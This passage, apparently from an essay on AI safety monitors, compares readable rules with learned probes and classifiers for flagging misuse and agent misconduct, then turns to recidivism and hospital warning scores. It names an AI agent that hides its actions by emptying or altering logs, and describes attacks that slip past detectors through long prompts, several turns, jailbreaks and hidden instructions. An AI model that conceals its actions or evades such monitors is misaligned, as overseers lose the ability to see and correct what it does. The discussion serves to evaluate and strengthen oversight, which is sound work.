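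- The company approves the monitor only for coding agents on its own servers.
- Someone other than the builder can check its verdicts.
- Staff watch for failures and changes in performance after release.
- A named person or body is responsible for it.
- A developer whose agent it flags can get reasons and appeal.
- The company has decided in advance which failures would make it restrict or withdraw the monitor.

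Each condition scores 1 if it is in place and properly documented, and 0 if not. The overall score is the lowest of the six, so a monitor that meets five conditions gets 0, even though its average is 0.83. A highly accurate monitor therefore still gets 0 if it offers no appeal. Konrad and colleagues count understanding the mechanism as useful evidence, but they treat it as neither necessary nor sufficient.

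The conditions apply equally to readable rules, but one of them, giving a reason for a flag on appeal, is easier for a readable rule to meet. A developer who appeals against a points rule can see which criterion added the points. With a probe, the company has to construct a reason, for instance by finding a small change to the transcript that would have removed the flag.

Medicine itself often falls short of the standard. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, which found that the documents for only 62 (9.0%) included a prospective study of the device after release. This weakens the analogy with drugs, since an opaque device depends heavily on such checks.

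### What learned detectors achieve

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked for cheap ways to detect requests for help with biological weapons. A separate classifier has to process each prompt from scratch, which adds about 25% to running costs when Claude 3.5 Haiku filters prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A probe avoids most of that cost because it uses activations that the guarded model computes anyway.

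The team trained its detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 versions of dangerous questions, some disguised in ways absent from the training data, and 2,500 prompts that human attackers had used to get harmful answers from a Claude model. The team scored the detectors with a variant of AUROC that covers only false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%.

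Retraining just the last layer of the guarded model produced a detector that performed about as well as a separate classifier that uses 25% as much compute as that model. Two kinds of linear probe performed between the separate classifiers that use 2% and 9%. The team could give only illustrative compute figures for its own methods, about 4% for the retrained layer and 0.1% for the least compute-intensive probes, because Anthropic keeps the model's architecture secret.

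A third probe, which averaged activations over the whole prompt, did worse than even the smallest classifier, at 0.6%. Averaging dilutes the signal from a short dangerous passage in a long text. If 10 tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 0.98 and the rest score 0.02, the average is only 0.03. One of the better probes instead keeps a running score, averaging each new token's score with the previous running score, and reports the highest value. After the 10 dangerous tokens, the running score is about 0.98.

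Pairing two detectors gave the best results for the money. Using a probe or the retrained layer as a first stage and the largest classifier as a second cut the cost more than tenfold with little loss of performance. At some settings the pair slightly outperformed the large classifier alone, probably because the first stage screened out many inputs that the second would have wrongly flagged.

Google reports more detailed results for its own probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. The probes detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to distinguish from ordinary security work. The researchers trained them on about 3,200 prompts, none of them long, and tested them on several kinds of prompt that differed from the training data, including some longer than 900,000 tokens. The table gives error rates for three of the probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash used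 as an LLM judge.

| Test | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google's selected probe | Plain attention probe | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding requests | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 14.1% | 6.7% | 10.1% | 11.4% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% | 10.0% | 13.7% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 6.1% | 3.0% | 87.9% | 99.1% |
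| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 13.5% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 63.3% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 8.7% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 70.5% |
| Attacks rewritten by a model missed | 20.7% | 42.5% | 43.4% | 47.6% |
| Overall weighted error | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.5% | 6.2% |

The overall error figure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Flash did best on that measure, but the selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. When the researchers let the probe decide the clear cases and sent the other 8% to Flash, the error was lower than with either alone, although the uncertainty was large. These findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

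The selected probe takes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest one, which is why it works on long prompts. The plain attention probe averages over the whole prompt. Tests on short attacks alone would have shown little difference between the two.

Real traffic is unlabeled, so a company might measure a detector that needs little compute against a stronger one. Suppose that at a false-positive rate of 1%, a probe catches 80% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags and 95% of those the classifier rates most serious. This would be encouraging, because the probe would miss the most serious cases less often than the others. But a harmful conversation that neither detector flagged would not count as a miss.

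### Why a search over programs doesn't produce a readable rule

Google's researchers also searched for better probes with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. The search tried about 2,500 designs, starting from a plain attention probe with a weighted error of 3.5%. The best design it found had a weighted error of 2.5%. People can read the resulting program, so it may seem to be a readable rule.

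The program does the following with a prompt:

1. A small neural network converts each token's activations into a list of numbers, H.
2. For each token, the program computes V = (W_proj H) × softplus(W_gate H), multiplying the two lists entry by entry. The second factor is always positive and sets how much of each number gets through.
3. For each position in V, it finds the highest and lowest values across all tokens and reverses the sign of the lowest.
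4. It multiplies these values by the weights in W_out and adds them up to get the score.

An auditor can follow every step of the code, but the steps are only arithmetic, with nothing specific to cyberattacks. Everything the detector has learned about attacks is in the weights of W_proj, W_gate, W_out and the small network, which come from training on labelled prompts. The same code would be a spam filter if it were trained on labelled emails. If the guarded model has 4,000 activations per token and the small network's first layer has 100 units, that layer alone has 400,000 weights, none of them attached to a named condition. The code for the log-tampering points rule, by contrast, contains the conditions and their points.

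Even the readable part became odd late in the search, when programs had comments about "Holographic Attention" and "frequency modulators", probably because one of the researchers' prompts had asked for crazy ideas. The search also exploited flaws in its scoring. When the researchers used AlphaEvolve to improve attack prompts, some versions grew so long that they crashed the servers, and the crashes counted as successes until the team changed the metric. Some of the apparent progress on probes came from lucky random starting weights. Choosing a detector by its measured performance depends on a sound measurement, and trying thousands of designs on the same data gives flaws in the measurement more chances to affect the choice.

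### Conditions the tests didn't cover

Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* treats reliabilism, the view that testing can justify trust in a model, as one of three responses to opaque medical models. Grote considers opacity a problem partly because it can make it harder to ensure that a model works beyond the data used to develop it. Good average scores can hide this problem.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, examined the gap between a good AUROC and a usable alarm. The alarm has to work for whole tasks, and a task may include many checks, each of which can raise a false alarm. If each check has a 5% false-positive rate and the checks are independent, an honest task with ten checks sets off an alarm about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40).

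Suppose a company then sets the detector's threshold at the highest score among n honest tasks. To be 95% confident that no more than 5% of future honest tasks will exceed it, the company needs 0.95^n to be at most 0.05, which takes at least 59 tasks. One of Gao's four settings had only 23 independent honest cases, so the procedure did not set a threshold there.

Even with enough cases, the calculation assumes that future tasks resemble the old ones. Gao tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent reads text containing hidden instructions from an attacker. A threshold meant to keep false alarms below 10% produced them in 14 of 75 cases, or 18.7%. A result that bad would occur only about 0.2% of the time if the new cases resembled those used to set the threshold. One probe with an AUROC of 0.92 caught none of the 38 cases with a successful attack when Gao set its threshold to limit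 false alarms to 5%.

These are small tests with one kind of attack and one fairly small agent model, and Gao doesn't conclude that probes fail in general. In the two other settings, adding activations to a text-only monitor raised detection at the threshold set for a 5% limit, from 38% to 64% for high-stakes requests and from 61% to 72% for predicting whether a model would refuse. On AgentDojo, the monitor without activations also exceeded the 10% limit, with false alarms in 20% of cases, so the failure was not limited to probes.

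A readable rule needs the same tests, and its threshold can fail in the same way, but an auditor can foresee some of its failures. If the company moves its logs to a folder that isn't on the rule's list, anyone who reads the rule can see that it no longer covers them. To find out whether a probe still covers them, the company has to run it on new transcripts.

### Monitoring and layers

Defenders of learned detectors answer that testing should continue after deployment and that no detector should work alone. In its May 2025 report on safeguards, Anthropic committed to checking whether its safeguards remain sufficient as attackers and defenders adapt. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic widened its classifiers' safety margin, which blocks more harmless requests near the boundary but gives greater confidence that harmful ones will be stopped. The company also relies on access controls, safety training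 and offline monitoring.

How much a second detector helps depends on how the company combines it with the first. Suppose two detectors each catch 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. If either can block a conversation, together they catch 99% and wrongly block about 2%. If both must agree, as in a two-stage filter, they catch 81% and wrongly block 0.01%. Cunningham and colleagues warn that if an attacker fools the weak first stage, the conversation never reaches the strong second one. They had not yet tested their detectors against attackers trying to beat them.

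Detection layers also have to be switched on to work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on any traffic through its human-feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging. The same setting would have made readable filters just as useless, but losing the measurements particularly weakens the case for learned detectors, because that case depends on measured performance.

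### Looking inside trained networks

Researchers can partly understand a trained detector by studying which internal patterns respond to which inputs, and they sometimes find failures that ordinary tests miss. If these methods could explain a detector fully and correctly, there would be much less reason to accept a less accurate rule because it is readable.

So far, understanding part of a network has not always let researchers fix it. Konrad and colleagues cite a clinical study in which researchers could detect hazards from a language model's internal activations more reliably than the model's answers reflected them, with a gap of 53 percentage points. This supports using probes, which can draw on information that never reaches the answer. But the study's methods for changing the model's internal workings could not correct its errors.

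In another study that Konrad and colleagues cite, prompting and further training changed models' behaviour more effectively than methods based on sparse autoencoders. Researchers still lack a complete account of how any large language model works, and some are developing more limited tools, such as ones that translate a model's internal activity into text.

Such a translation gives an auditor weaker access than reading a rule does. For the agent that emptied its log, a tool might describe the model as "concealing an action from the user". An auditor could easily understand that description but would still need to test how often such descriptions are true.

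## Readable rules built on learned concepts

A rule can also take a description such as "concealing an action from the user" as an input. A possible middle course is to train a network to recognise simple concepts like this, then combine them into a verdict with a short formula that people can read. In the log-tampering example, the points rule missed an agent that altered a log through a script. A network trained to recognise "the agent alters a log" might catch this case, and the rest of the rule could stay the same.

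The design goes back to concept-bottleneck models, which researchers first used mainly on images. These models predict concepts that people have chosen, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and compute their answers from those concepts alone. A person who notices a wrongly predicted concept can correct it and see how the answer changes.

A reader can follow how a rule of this kind uses its concepts, but not how the network recognises them. The design still makes disputes easier to settle. A developer whose agent was flagged can argue that the agent never altered a log, or that altering a log shouldn't count in this case, and an auditor can check each claim separately.

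### Twenty-three elements and a formula

Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, borrowed the idea from computer security, where defenders share short rules for spotting intrusions and malicious files. Their rules draw on a set of 23 concepts, which they call cognitive elements. Seven are instructions to the user, such as to click a link or send money. Three are tasks, such as creating content, and six are behaviours, such as making threats or posing as a human. The other seven are topics, such as taxation and payment tools.

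The team trains its detector on "excitation data", short texts that each show a single element:

1. GPT-4.1 writes several hundred short texts for each element. For "threaten", one might be "You will regret this unless you pay me."
2. The model that the company wants to monitor, Mistral-7B in the main tests, receives each text with an instruction to think about the element while revising the text.
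3. As Mistral writes its revision, the team records activations for every new token from a band of middle and late layers (a layer is one of the model's successive stages of computation).
4. A small recurrent network, which reads tokens in order and carries information forward, learns to turn these activations into 23 probabilities, one for each element.

When the team fed in the texts without the second step's instruction, the activations matched the intended elements less well.

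In use, the system compares each probability with a threshold and records which elements have appeared so far, usually over the whole conversation. The rules are Boolean formulas, which combine yes-or-no values with AND, OR and NOT. The phishing rule is

create content AND (tell the user to click or enter something OR tell the user to provide something OR personal information)

Suppose someone asks Mistral for an email telling customers that their bank account is locked, with a link to a sign-in page. "Create content" might pass its threshold in the first line of the draft, and "click or enter" might pass when Mistral writes the link. At that token the formula becomes true, and the system can stop the model. If the person had only asked how phishing works, the network might detect "personal information" in the answer, but the formula would stay false unless the network also detected "create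 content".

The formula has no element for deception. Anyone who reads it can see that an honest newsletter with a "click here to register" button would also satisfy it, and could suggest adding one. A reader can also spot a small mistake in the paper. The verbal version of the rule lists "grant", but the formula uses the element for providing information instead of the separate one for granting access.

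An owner who wants a graded score can take the geometric mean of the probabilities of the elements a rule requires. For two elements at 0.9 each, the score is 0.9. For one at 0.95 and the other at 0.05, the score is √(0.95 × 0.05), or about 0.22, so a strong signal for one element can't make up for the absence of another.

Once the network can recognise an element, people can use it in new rules without retraining anything. New elements require new texts and more training. For one test, the team wrote a rule for chatbots that covertly promote a medical service while appearing to give neutral advice:

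healthcare AND (being deceptive OR promoting) AND (build trust OR role playing)

It caught 73% of 250 such conversations and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 harmless ones. GPT-4, used as a judge, caught 24% and flagged none of the harmless ones.

### Generated dialogues and natural ones

In the main test, Rozenfeld and colleagues compared GAVEL with a classifier trained on the same kind of activations to recognise nine categories of misuse directly. GAVEL had an average AUROC of 0.99 and a false-positive rate of about 0, compared with 0.97 and 0.07 for the classifier. More than half of the classifier's false-positive total came from phishing, where it flagged 35% of the harmless conversations. The team concludes that detectors trained on broad datasets learn irrelevant patterns, and that defining elements separately avoids this.

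That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. GPT-4.1 generated both the texts that define the elements and the test dialogues, so GAVEL may have benefited from their shared style. The team also trained the rival classifier on 9,000 harmful dialogues and lists no harmless ones in its training data. A company building a detector would normally include harmless examples, so a better learned detector is probably available.

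The result also reverses on other data. The team ran both systems on 1,000 conversations that it describes as natural, from two public collections. GAVEL's false-positive rate was 8.8% on the UltraChat conversations, against 3% for the classifier. On the DialogueSum conversations, the rates were 0.8% and 0%.

A filter with an 8.8% false-positive rate would flag about 88,000 of every million harmless conversations, whereas Anthropic's filter flagged 0.05% of all traffic in its trial run. GAVEL's false-positive rates also vary between the team's tables, which give 0%, 4% and 14% for the rule against e-commerce scams.

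Some false alarms may occur because the rules apply to a whole conversation. The rule against tax scams is "threaten AND taxation", and the two elements can appear at any point. Someone who asks for help with a tax form and later wants a threatening speech for a thriller would satisfy it. A shorter window would help here, but it would miss scams that develop slowly.

GAVEL adds less than 1% to the time Mistral needs for each token. In July, SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) described GAVEL as still a research project.

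### Rules made from features that already exist

GAVEL's users have to choose each concept and generate examples of it. A sparse autoencoder produces thousands of candidate concepts without anyone specifying them in advance, and public websites list machine-written labels for many of them. If these candidates matched the concepts a model uses, probes built on them might be more accurate as well as easier to read.

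Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 classification tasks. For each task, they used a separate validation set to choose the best probe, first from five ordinary kinds of activation probe, then from those five plus probes built on SAE features. SAE probes were chosen for 14 tasks, but including them slightly lowered average performance on new test data. SAE probes gave no consistent gain when training examples were scarce, classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong. They often did worse than ordinary probes when the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance because the test texts had been translated.

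Readability is therefore the main argument for using SAE features in a scoring rule, but a weighted sum of 200 named features is still hard to follow. In *GATEWATCH*, Spanioli and David (November 2026) looked for much shorter rules. They used 24 of the same tasks, the language model Gemma-2-9B, and ready-made SAEs for each of its 42 layers.

They first turn each feature into yes-or-no values. A feature "fires" at a token if its value there exceeds a threshold supplied with the SAE. For each text, the program records whether the feature fires at the last token, whether it fires anywhere, and whether it fires at least twice. With about 16,000 features per layer, this gives roughly two million yes-or-no inputs.

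To choose among them, the program ranks each input by its firing asymmetry:

r = | P(input is 1, given a positive case) − P(input is 1, given a negative case) |

If a feature fires somewhere in 60% of spam messages and 10% of legitimate ones, its asymmetry is the difference, 0.5. The program keeps the features with the highest asymmetry and chooses how many by testing the resulting rules on validation data.

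Because this method evaluates each input separately, it can miss useful pairs. Suppose that in every positive case exactly one of two features fires, and in every negative case either both fire or neither does. If each feature fires in half of the positive cases and half of the negative cases, each has an asymmetry of 0. The program may then discard both, although together they classify every case correctly. Spanioli and David acknowledge this limitation.

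### Three ways to build a circuit

The program then combines the selected inputs into a circuit, a formula made of two-input logic gates. The gates can be AND, OR or XOR (true when exactly one input is true). The limit is usually five gates, not counting NOT. Spanioli and David tried three methods.

**Compile** starts with an ordinary weighted sum and rounds its weights to whole numbers. For example, the result might be "answer yes if 2a + 2b − 4c − 1 is at least 0", where a, b and c are each 0 or 1. Either a or b is enough for a yes, but c always prevents it. Software for designing computer chips can therefore replace the sum with "(a OR b) AND NOT c", which always gives the same answer. Real circuits are much larger, and those built from layer 20 alone averaged 6,157 gates before pruning, too many for anyone to read. Compile then prunes the circuit by replacing gates with 0, 1 or one of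 their own inputs, choosing the replacements that do the least harm on validation data.

**Search** tries many formulas, varies the promising ones, and favours short formulas that fit the training examples. It had the highest average accuracy of the three.

**Train** starts with a network in which every gate is a weighted mixture of all 16 possible functions of two yes-or-no inputs. Training adjusts the mixtures, and the program then keeps only the function with the largest weight at each gate.

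The shortest rule they print, built with Train, sorts support tickets into IT and human resources (HR). The whole rule is

HR if feature 15919 of layer 9 fires at the last token OR feature 11269 of layer 41 fires at the last token

To apply the rule, the program takes the 3,584 activations for the ticket's last token at layer 9, multiplies them by the feature's stored weights, adds a constant, and compares the result with the threshold. It does the same for the other feature at layer 41. If either result exceeds its threshold, the ticket goes to HR.

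This rule classified 72.7% of 403 test tickets correctly, compared with 62.0% for a probe that could use all 16,000 features of layer 20 and 70.8% for the best ordinary activation probe. The first feature's label is "instances of employment discrimination and related legal terms", which clearly relates to HR. But the rule uses this feature's value only at the last token, where the model's activations also reflect earlier words. An auditor would have to test some ordinary questions about holiday pay to learn how the rule treats them.

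### Where the accuracy is lost

Across the 24 tasks, the five-gate rules from Search used an average of 3.8 features and reached a mean accuracy of 80.49%. The full SAE probe reached 81.66% and the best activation probe 83.84%. The rules' 1.17 percentage point gap to the SAE probe could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.6 points behind to 1.3 points ahead.

The comparison is not like for like, however. The two rival probes read only the last token at layer 20, while the rules could draw on every token and all 42 layers. Spanioli and David also tested the rules with less access:

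| Method | What it reads | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best activation probe | Layer 20, last token | 83.84% |
| Full SAE probe | Layer 20, last token | 81.66% |
| Five-gate rule | Layer 20, last token | 74.02% |
| Five-gate rule | All layers, last token | 78.54% |
| Five-gate rule | All layers, all tokens | 80.49% |

With equal access, the rules trail the SAE probe by 7.64 points. Access to more layers and tokens lets the rules recover most of that gap. This is a practical advantage, because reading a few features from many layers takes little memory. But a learned detector could use the extra layers and tokens too, and Spanioli and David did not train one that chose its own features from all of them. The rules may therefore lose more accuracy than the 3.35 points between the best rule and the best activation probe.

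The averages also hide how sharply the rules' performance against the SAE probe varied by kind of task. On 13 content tasks, where the answer depends on which concepts appear in the text, the rules beat the probe by an average of 2.57 points. They did well at recognising five-star reviews, for example. On 11 relational tasks, where the answer depends on how parts of a text relate to one another, they trailed by 5.58 points. These tasks included judging whether two sentences mean the same thing and whether an excuse justifies breaking a duty.

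A list of the concepts present in a text can't distinguish "the manager reported the clerk" from "the clerk reported the manager". A rule can handle such cases only if one of its features already captures the relation. Many safety judgments depend on such relations. For example, deleting a log is acceptable if the instructions included deleting that log, so detecting "deletion" and "permission" somewhere in the transcript isn't enough.

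Some individual results are fragile. The largest loss, 14.1 points on a test of truthful answers, amounts to 14 questions out of 99. The rules beat the SAE probe on ten tasks, one of which was detecting AI-generated text. The rule scored 98.84% on that task, the same as always choosing the majority class, which makes up 98.8% of the test examples.

To test whether the Boolean form itself caused the loss of accuracy, Spanioli and David gave the features chosen by Search to four other classifiers, including a neural network and a decision tree. These scored between 80.39% and 80.61%, almost the same as the rules' 80.49%. This result fits Rudin's view that complex methods add little once the inputs are meaningful, but it also has a simpler explanation. Four yes-or-no inputs can form only 16 patterns, and a classifier can only assign an answer to each one. A short formula can often express the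 best assignment or something close to it.

Most of the loss must therefore come earlier, when the program reduces a text to a few yes-or-no values. In an earlier experiment on recognising sadness in tweets, 95% of the examples had the same eight feature values as an example with the opposite label, so no classifier using only those features could get both right. With 128 features, only 0.2% of the examples had this problem, but most combinations of values in the test data had never appeared in training, and nobody could read a rule with so many inputs.

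### When the label is wrong

The central objection to both systems is that the inputs to a readable formula may not match their labels. An auditor who reads "threaten AND taxation" understands the rule only if the network's "threaten" detector responds to threats. Otherwise the formula may be more misleading than an obvious black box, because it seems to need no further explanation.

Wrong and puzzling feature labels are easy to find. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that picks out places in Italy almost perfectly (AUROC 0.989), but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Spanioli and David give a rule that classifies sentences as grammatical or not with 80% accuracy. One of its features has a label about financial or scientific results, and another has a label about legal terms. Either the labels are wrong or the rule relies on an accidental pattern in the data,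 and we can't tell which from the formula.

A label can also be accurate for the texts it was based on but not for others. A language model usually writes the label after seeing the texts on which a feature fires most strongly. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, chose features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described the sentence's content. When Karne reworded the English, the features failed to fire in 7% to 15% of cases, depending on the layer. In Serbian they failed in 21% to 30%, though the labels mentioned no such limit. For example, a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a Polish skier but not on the same sentence in Serbian Cyrillic. Karne had selected the features for working in English and Russian, which probably exaggerates the gap.

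Errors in detecting concepts also cause errors in the rule, as they do when a company combines whole detectors. AND makes a rule miss more cases, and OR causes more false alarms. With NOT, a missed concept causes a false alarm. For example, if a log-tampering rule exempts agents whose instructions ask for clean-up and the network fails to detect that request, the rule flags an honest agent.

### Testing the concepts one at a time

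Supporters can reply that concepts are easier to check than whole verdicts. People are more likely to agree on whether a passage contains a threat than on whether a conversation is harmful. When a GAVEL rule flags a conversation, a reviewer can see which elements triggered it and at which tokens. If a polite payment reminder triggered "threaten", the reviewer knows which part of the system to fix.

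GAVEL also has an advantage over labelled SAE features because people define each concept before training. The network can then be tested against that definition, whereas an SAE feature's label is a guess about what the feature does. In tests on four kinds of misuse, elements trained on English texts worked about as well in Spanish and Mandarin, where the rules caught between 86% and 98% of harmful conversations. Both languages are widely used, so this doesn't rule out failures like the ones Karne found in Serbian. The network may also have learned something that GPT-4.1's texts have in common besides the intended concept.

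SAE features have no such specification. *DECODE* (2026) notes that there is no correct explanation to check a feature's label against, and that researchers often inspect only about a hundred features by hand. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how agents use tools, treats its labels as aids for the reader rather than definitive names.

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial remedy by discarding features whose labels fail a test. A language model writes a label for each feature from sample documents. A separate call, given only the label and 50 documents, predicts how strongly the feature responds to each document. The team keeps a feature if the predicted and actual rankings correlate at 0.7 or higher, then combines the remaining features in a weighted sum that estimates whether an AI wrote a text. The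 sum can still be long, but every term has a label that passed the test.

The version that did best on unfamiliar text was much less accurate than an ordinary neural detector on familiar text. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it caught 81.4% of AI-written texts like those in its training data, while the neural detector caught 98.9%. But on a test set with new kinds of text, it caught 89.2% and the neural detector only 53.2%. This advantage probably didn't come from the labels, since the same system did about as well on that set before the team removed the poorly labelled features. When the team instead built the sum on the neural detector's own activations, it kept most of that detector's accuracy on familiar text but also its weakness on new text.

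The labels did help the team see what its detectors relied on. The strongest signs that AI had written a peer review included the word "thorough" and a particular way of formatting headings. One formatting feature was active in 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o and 11 by people. An auditor can ask whether such a sign is fair evidence or a quirk of one model that may be absent from the next version.

The team tested whether the labels describe what affects the score by having a language model rewrite documents to remove one labelled feature at a time. For the version that did best on new text, the score moved in the expected direction for 81% of features on general text and 92% on peer reviews.

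Even a high label score can be misleading. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" appears in the data only after "Hello", the label "the name Tom" gets a perfect score. In an informal check, the team had language models turn some labels into exact search patterns and compared these with the features' behaviour. About half the labels were almost perfect. The others were too broad to varying degrees, so a reader would expect those features to fire in cases where they don't.

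## The accuracy cost when the inputs are measurements

Readable rules should do best on named measurements, because a column headed "age" nearly always contains ages, whereas a feature label such as "threaten" may be wrong. Rudin's claim that black boxes need not be more accurate is also about this kind of data. Safety tools use some measurements, such as the number of files an agent deleted or the amount of data leaving a server, but most of the evidence on accuracy comes from courts, hospitals and industrial sensors.

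### Predicting new criminal charges

To find out whether a short rule could match COMPAS, the secret formula that American courts use, Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, introduced a search method called CORELS. Rudin was one of the team. They used the records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, who had received a COMPAS score before trial. Within two years, 46% of them faced a new charge. CORELS produces a rule list, which a reader goes through in order until one line applies. A typical result was:

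1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior convictions, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior convictions, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

CORELS minimises the share of wrong verdicts on the training data plus a penalty for each rule. The penalty here was 0.005, so with about 6,200 training records, an extra rule was worth adding only if it reduced the number of wrong verdicts by more than 31. To avoid checking every possible list, the program calculates the lowest total that each unfinished list could still reach. Suppose the best complete list so far has a total of 0.345. An unfinished list with four rules that already misjudge 33% of all records can't get below 0.33 + 4 × 0.005 = 0.35, so the program discards it and every longer list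 that begins with it. When no candidates remain, the program has proved that no list of the same kind has a lower total on the training data than the one it found.

On records held back from training, the lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%. The difference, five people in every 1,000, was much smaller than the variation between the ten test samples. Always predicting "no new charge" would have been right about 54% of the time. The team also trained eight other kinds of model, including random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. None differed significantly from the rest in accuracy.

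Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College reached a similar result in 2018 with data from the same county. Their simplest model used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. It was right 67% of the time, against 65% for COMPAS, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018). Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* gives 66.6% for a version with seven inputs, so the other five did not measurably improve accuracy.

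The study became better known for finding that online volunteers, who judged 1,000 of the defendants from short descriptions, did almost as well as COMPAS. *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, by Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, objects that the design helped the volunteers by showing them only relevant facts and telling them after each answer whether it was right. It adds that COMPAS still beat the volunteers by a statistically significant margin. Neither point affects the comparison between COMPAS and the two-input model. Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) and found that volunteers were right 64% of the time, COMPAS 65% and a logistic regression 68%.

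Dressel and Farid contrasted their two inputs with 137 for COMPAS. Equivant, which makes COMPAS, replies in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 describe a person's needs and do not affect the risk score. If so, the contrast is less striking, and many of the typing errors that worry Rudin would leave the score unchanged. Equivant also criticises the study for lacking an independent validation sample.

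Like COMPAS, the short lists wrongly flagged Black defendants much more often than white ones. Angelino and colleagues say the likely reason is that Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 past crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. Anyone who reads the lists can see that they count youth and past convictions against people, and can argue about whether they should.

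How much accuracy a readable rule loses also depends on how well someone searches for the rule. Earlier researchers had built a points rule to help New York police decide whom to search for weapons. They started with a regression on 7,705 variables, kept three, and rounded their weights to 3, 1 and 1. Angelino and colleagues compared this rule with CORELS on 325,800 police searches, about 3.3% of which had found an illegal weapon. The points rule had to select over 30% of the searches to recover about as many weapons as the best CORELS list did with well under 25%, a difference of more than 16,000 searches. Both rules were short and readable, so someone who had tested only the points rule would have overestimated how much accuracy is lost by requiring a readable rule.

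### Hospital patients who get worse

Hospitals have used points scores for decades to spot patients who are getting worse. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), from Britain's Royal College of Physicians, gives points for abnormal vital signs. A patient gets 2 points for taking 22 breaths a minute, 2 for receiving extra oxygen, and 1 for a pulse of 95. If everything else is normal, the total is 5, the usual threshold for an urgent review.

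*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared NEWS with five other scores on 362,926 hospital stays at seven hospital sites in the northeastern United States. In 16,693 of the stays, the patient died on a ward or had to move from a ward to intensive care. One of the five was eCART, a learned detector that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. Another was the Epic Deterioration Index. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* notes that Epic, the health-records company behind the index, hasn't published its structure or parameters.

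NEWS, with an AUROC of 0.829, did clearly worse than one opaque commercial score, eCART (0.895), and better than another, the Epic index (0.808). It did about as well as a third commercial score, the Rothman Index (0.828).

To compare alarms, the team chose thresholds for the other scores that matched NEWS as closely as possible on individual readings, using recall at the lower threshold and the false-positive rate at the higher one. The table counts whole hospital stays, using the team's figures.

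| Score | Threshold | Deteriorations missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS | Lower (5) | 2,638 | 101,246 |
| eCART | Lower (94) | 2,704 | 59,772 |
| Epic index | Lower (41) | 3,008 | 107,786 |
| NEWS | Higher (7) | 5,455 | 40,253 |
| eCART | Higher (97) | 3,982 | 33,971 |
| Epic index | Higher (54) | 7,726 | 29,029 |

At the lower threshold, NEWS missed 66 fewer patients than eCART but raised 41,474 more false alarms, or about 114 per 1,000 stays. At the higher threshold, it missed 1,473 more patients and raised 6,282 more false alarms. It is hard to infer either result from the AUROC difference of 0.066. At the higher threshold, staff had a median of 11 hours' warning from eCART, 8 from NEWS and 1 from the Epic index.

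These counts are generous to all three scores. A deterioration counts as caught if the score passed the threshold at any time beforehand, even days earlier, and the study doesn't show whether staff already knew the patient was getting worse. Some of the researchers also had ties to AgileMD, the company that makes eCART. However, eCART's lead over NEWS is similar in its own validation study, *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, where it had an AUROC of 0.834, against 0.766 for NEWS. The evidence on the Epic index is less consistent. Edelson and colleagues cite two studies, from Michigan and Vanderbilt, in which it appeared to do better than NEWS.

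Epic also sold hospitals a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. They measured an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold they tested, the model flagged 18% of stays but caught only a third of the sepsis cases. It missed 1,709 patients and raised about 6,100 false alarms, roughly seven for each case it caught.

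The sepsis model was a form of logistic regression, so it was opaque mainly because Epic kept it secret. The Michigan team did not compare it with a readable rule, so their result can't show how much accuracy such a rule loses. It does show the danger of measuring that loss from a maker's own figures, because a hospital that had compared a points score with Epic's reported AUROC would have greatly overestimated the accuracy it lost by choosing the points score.

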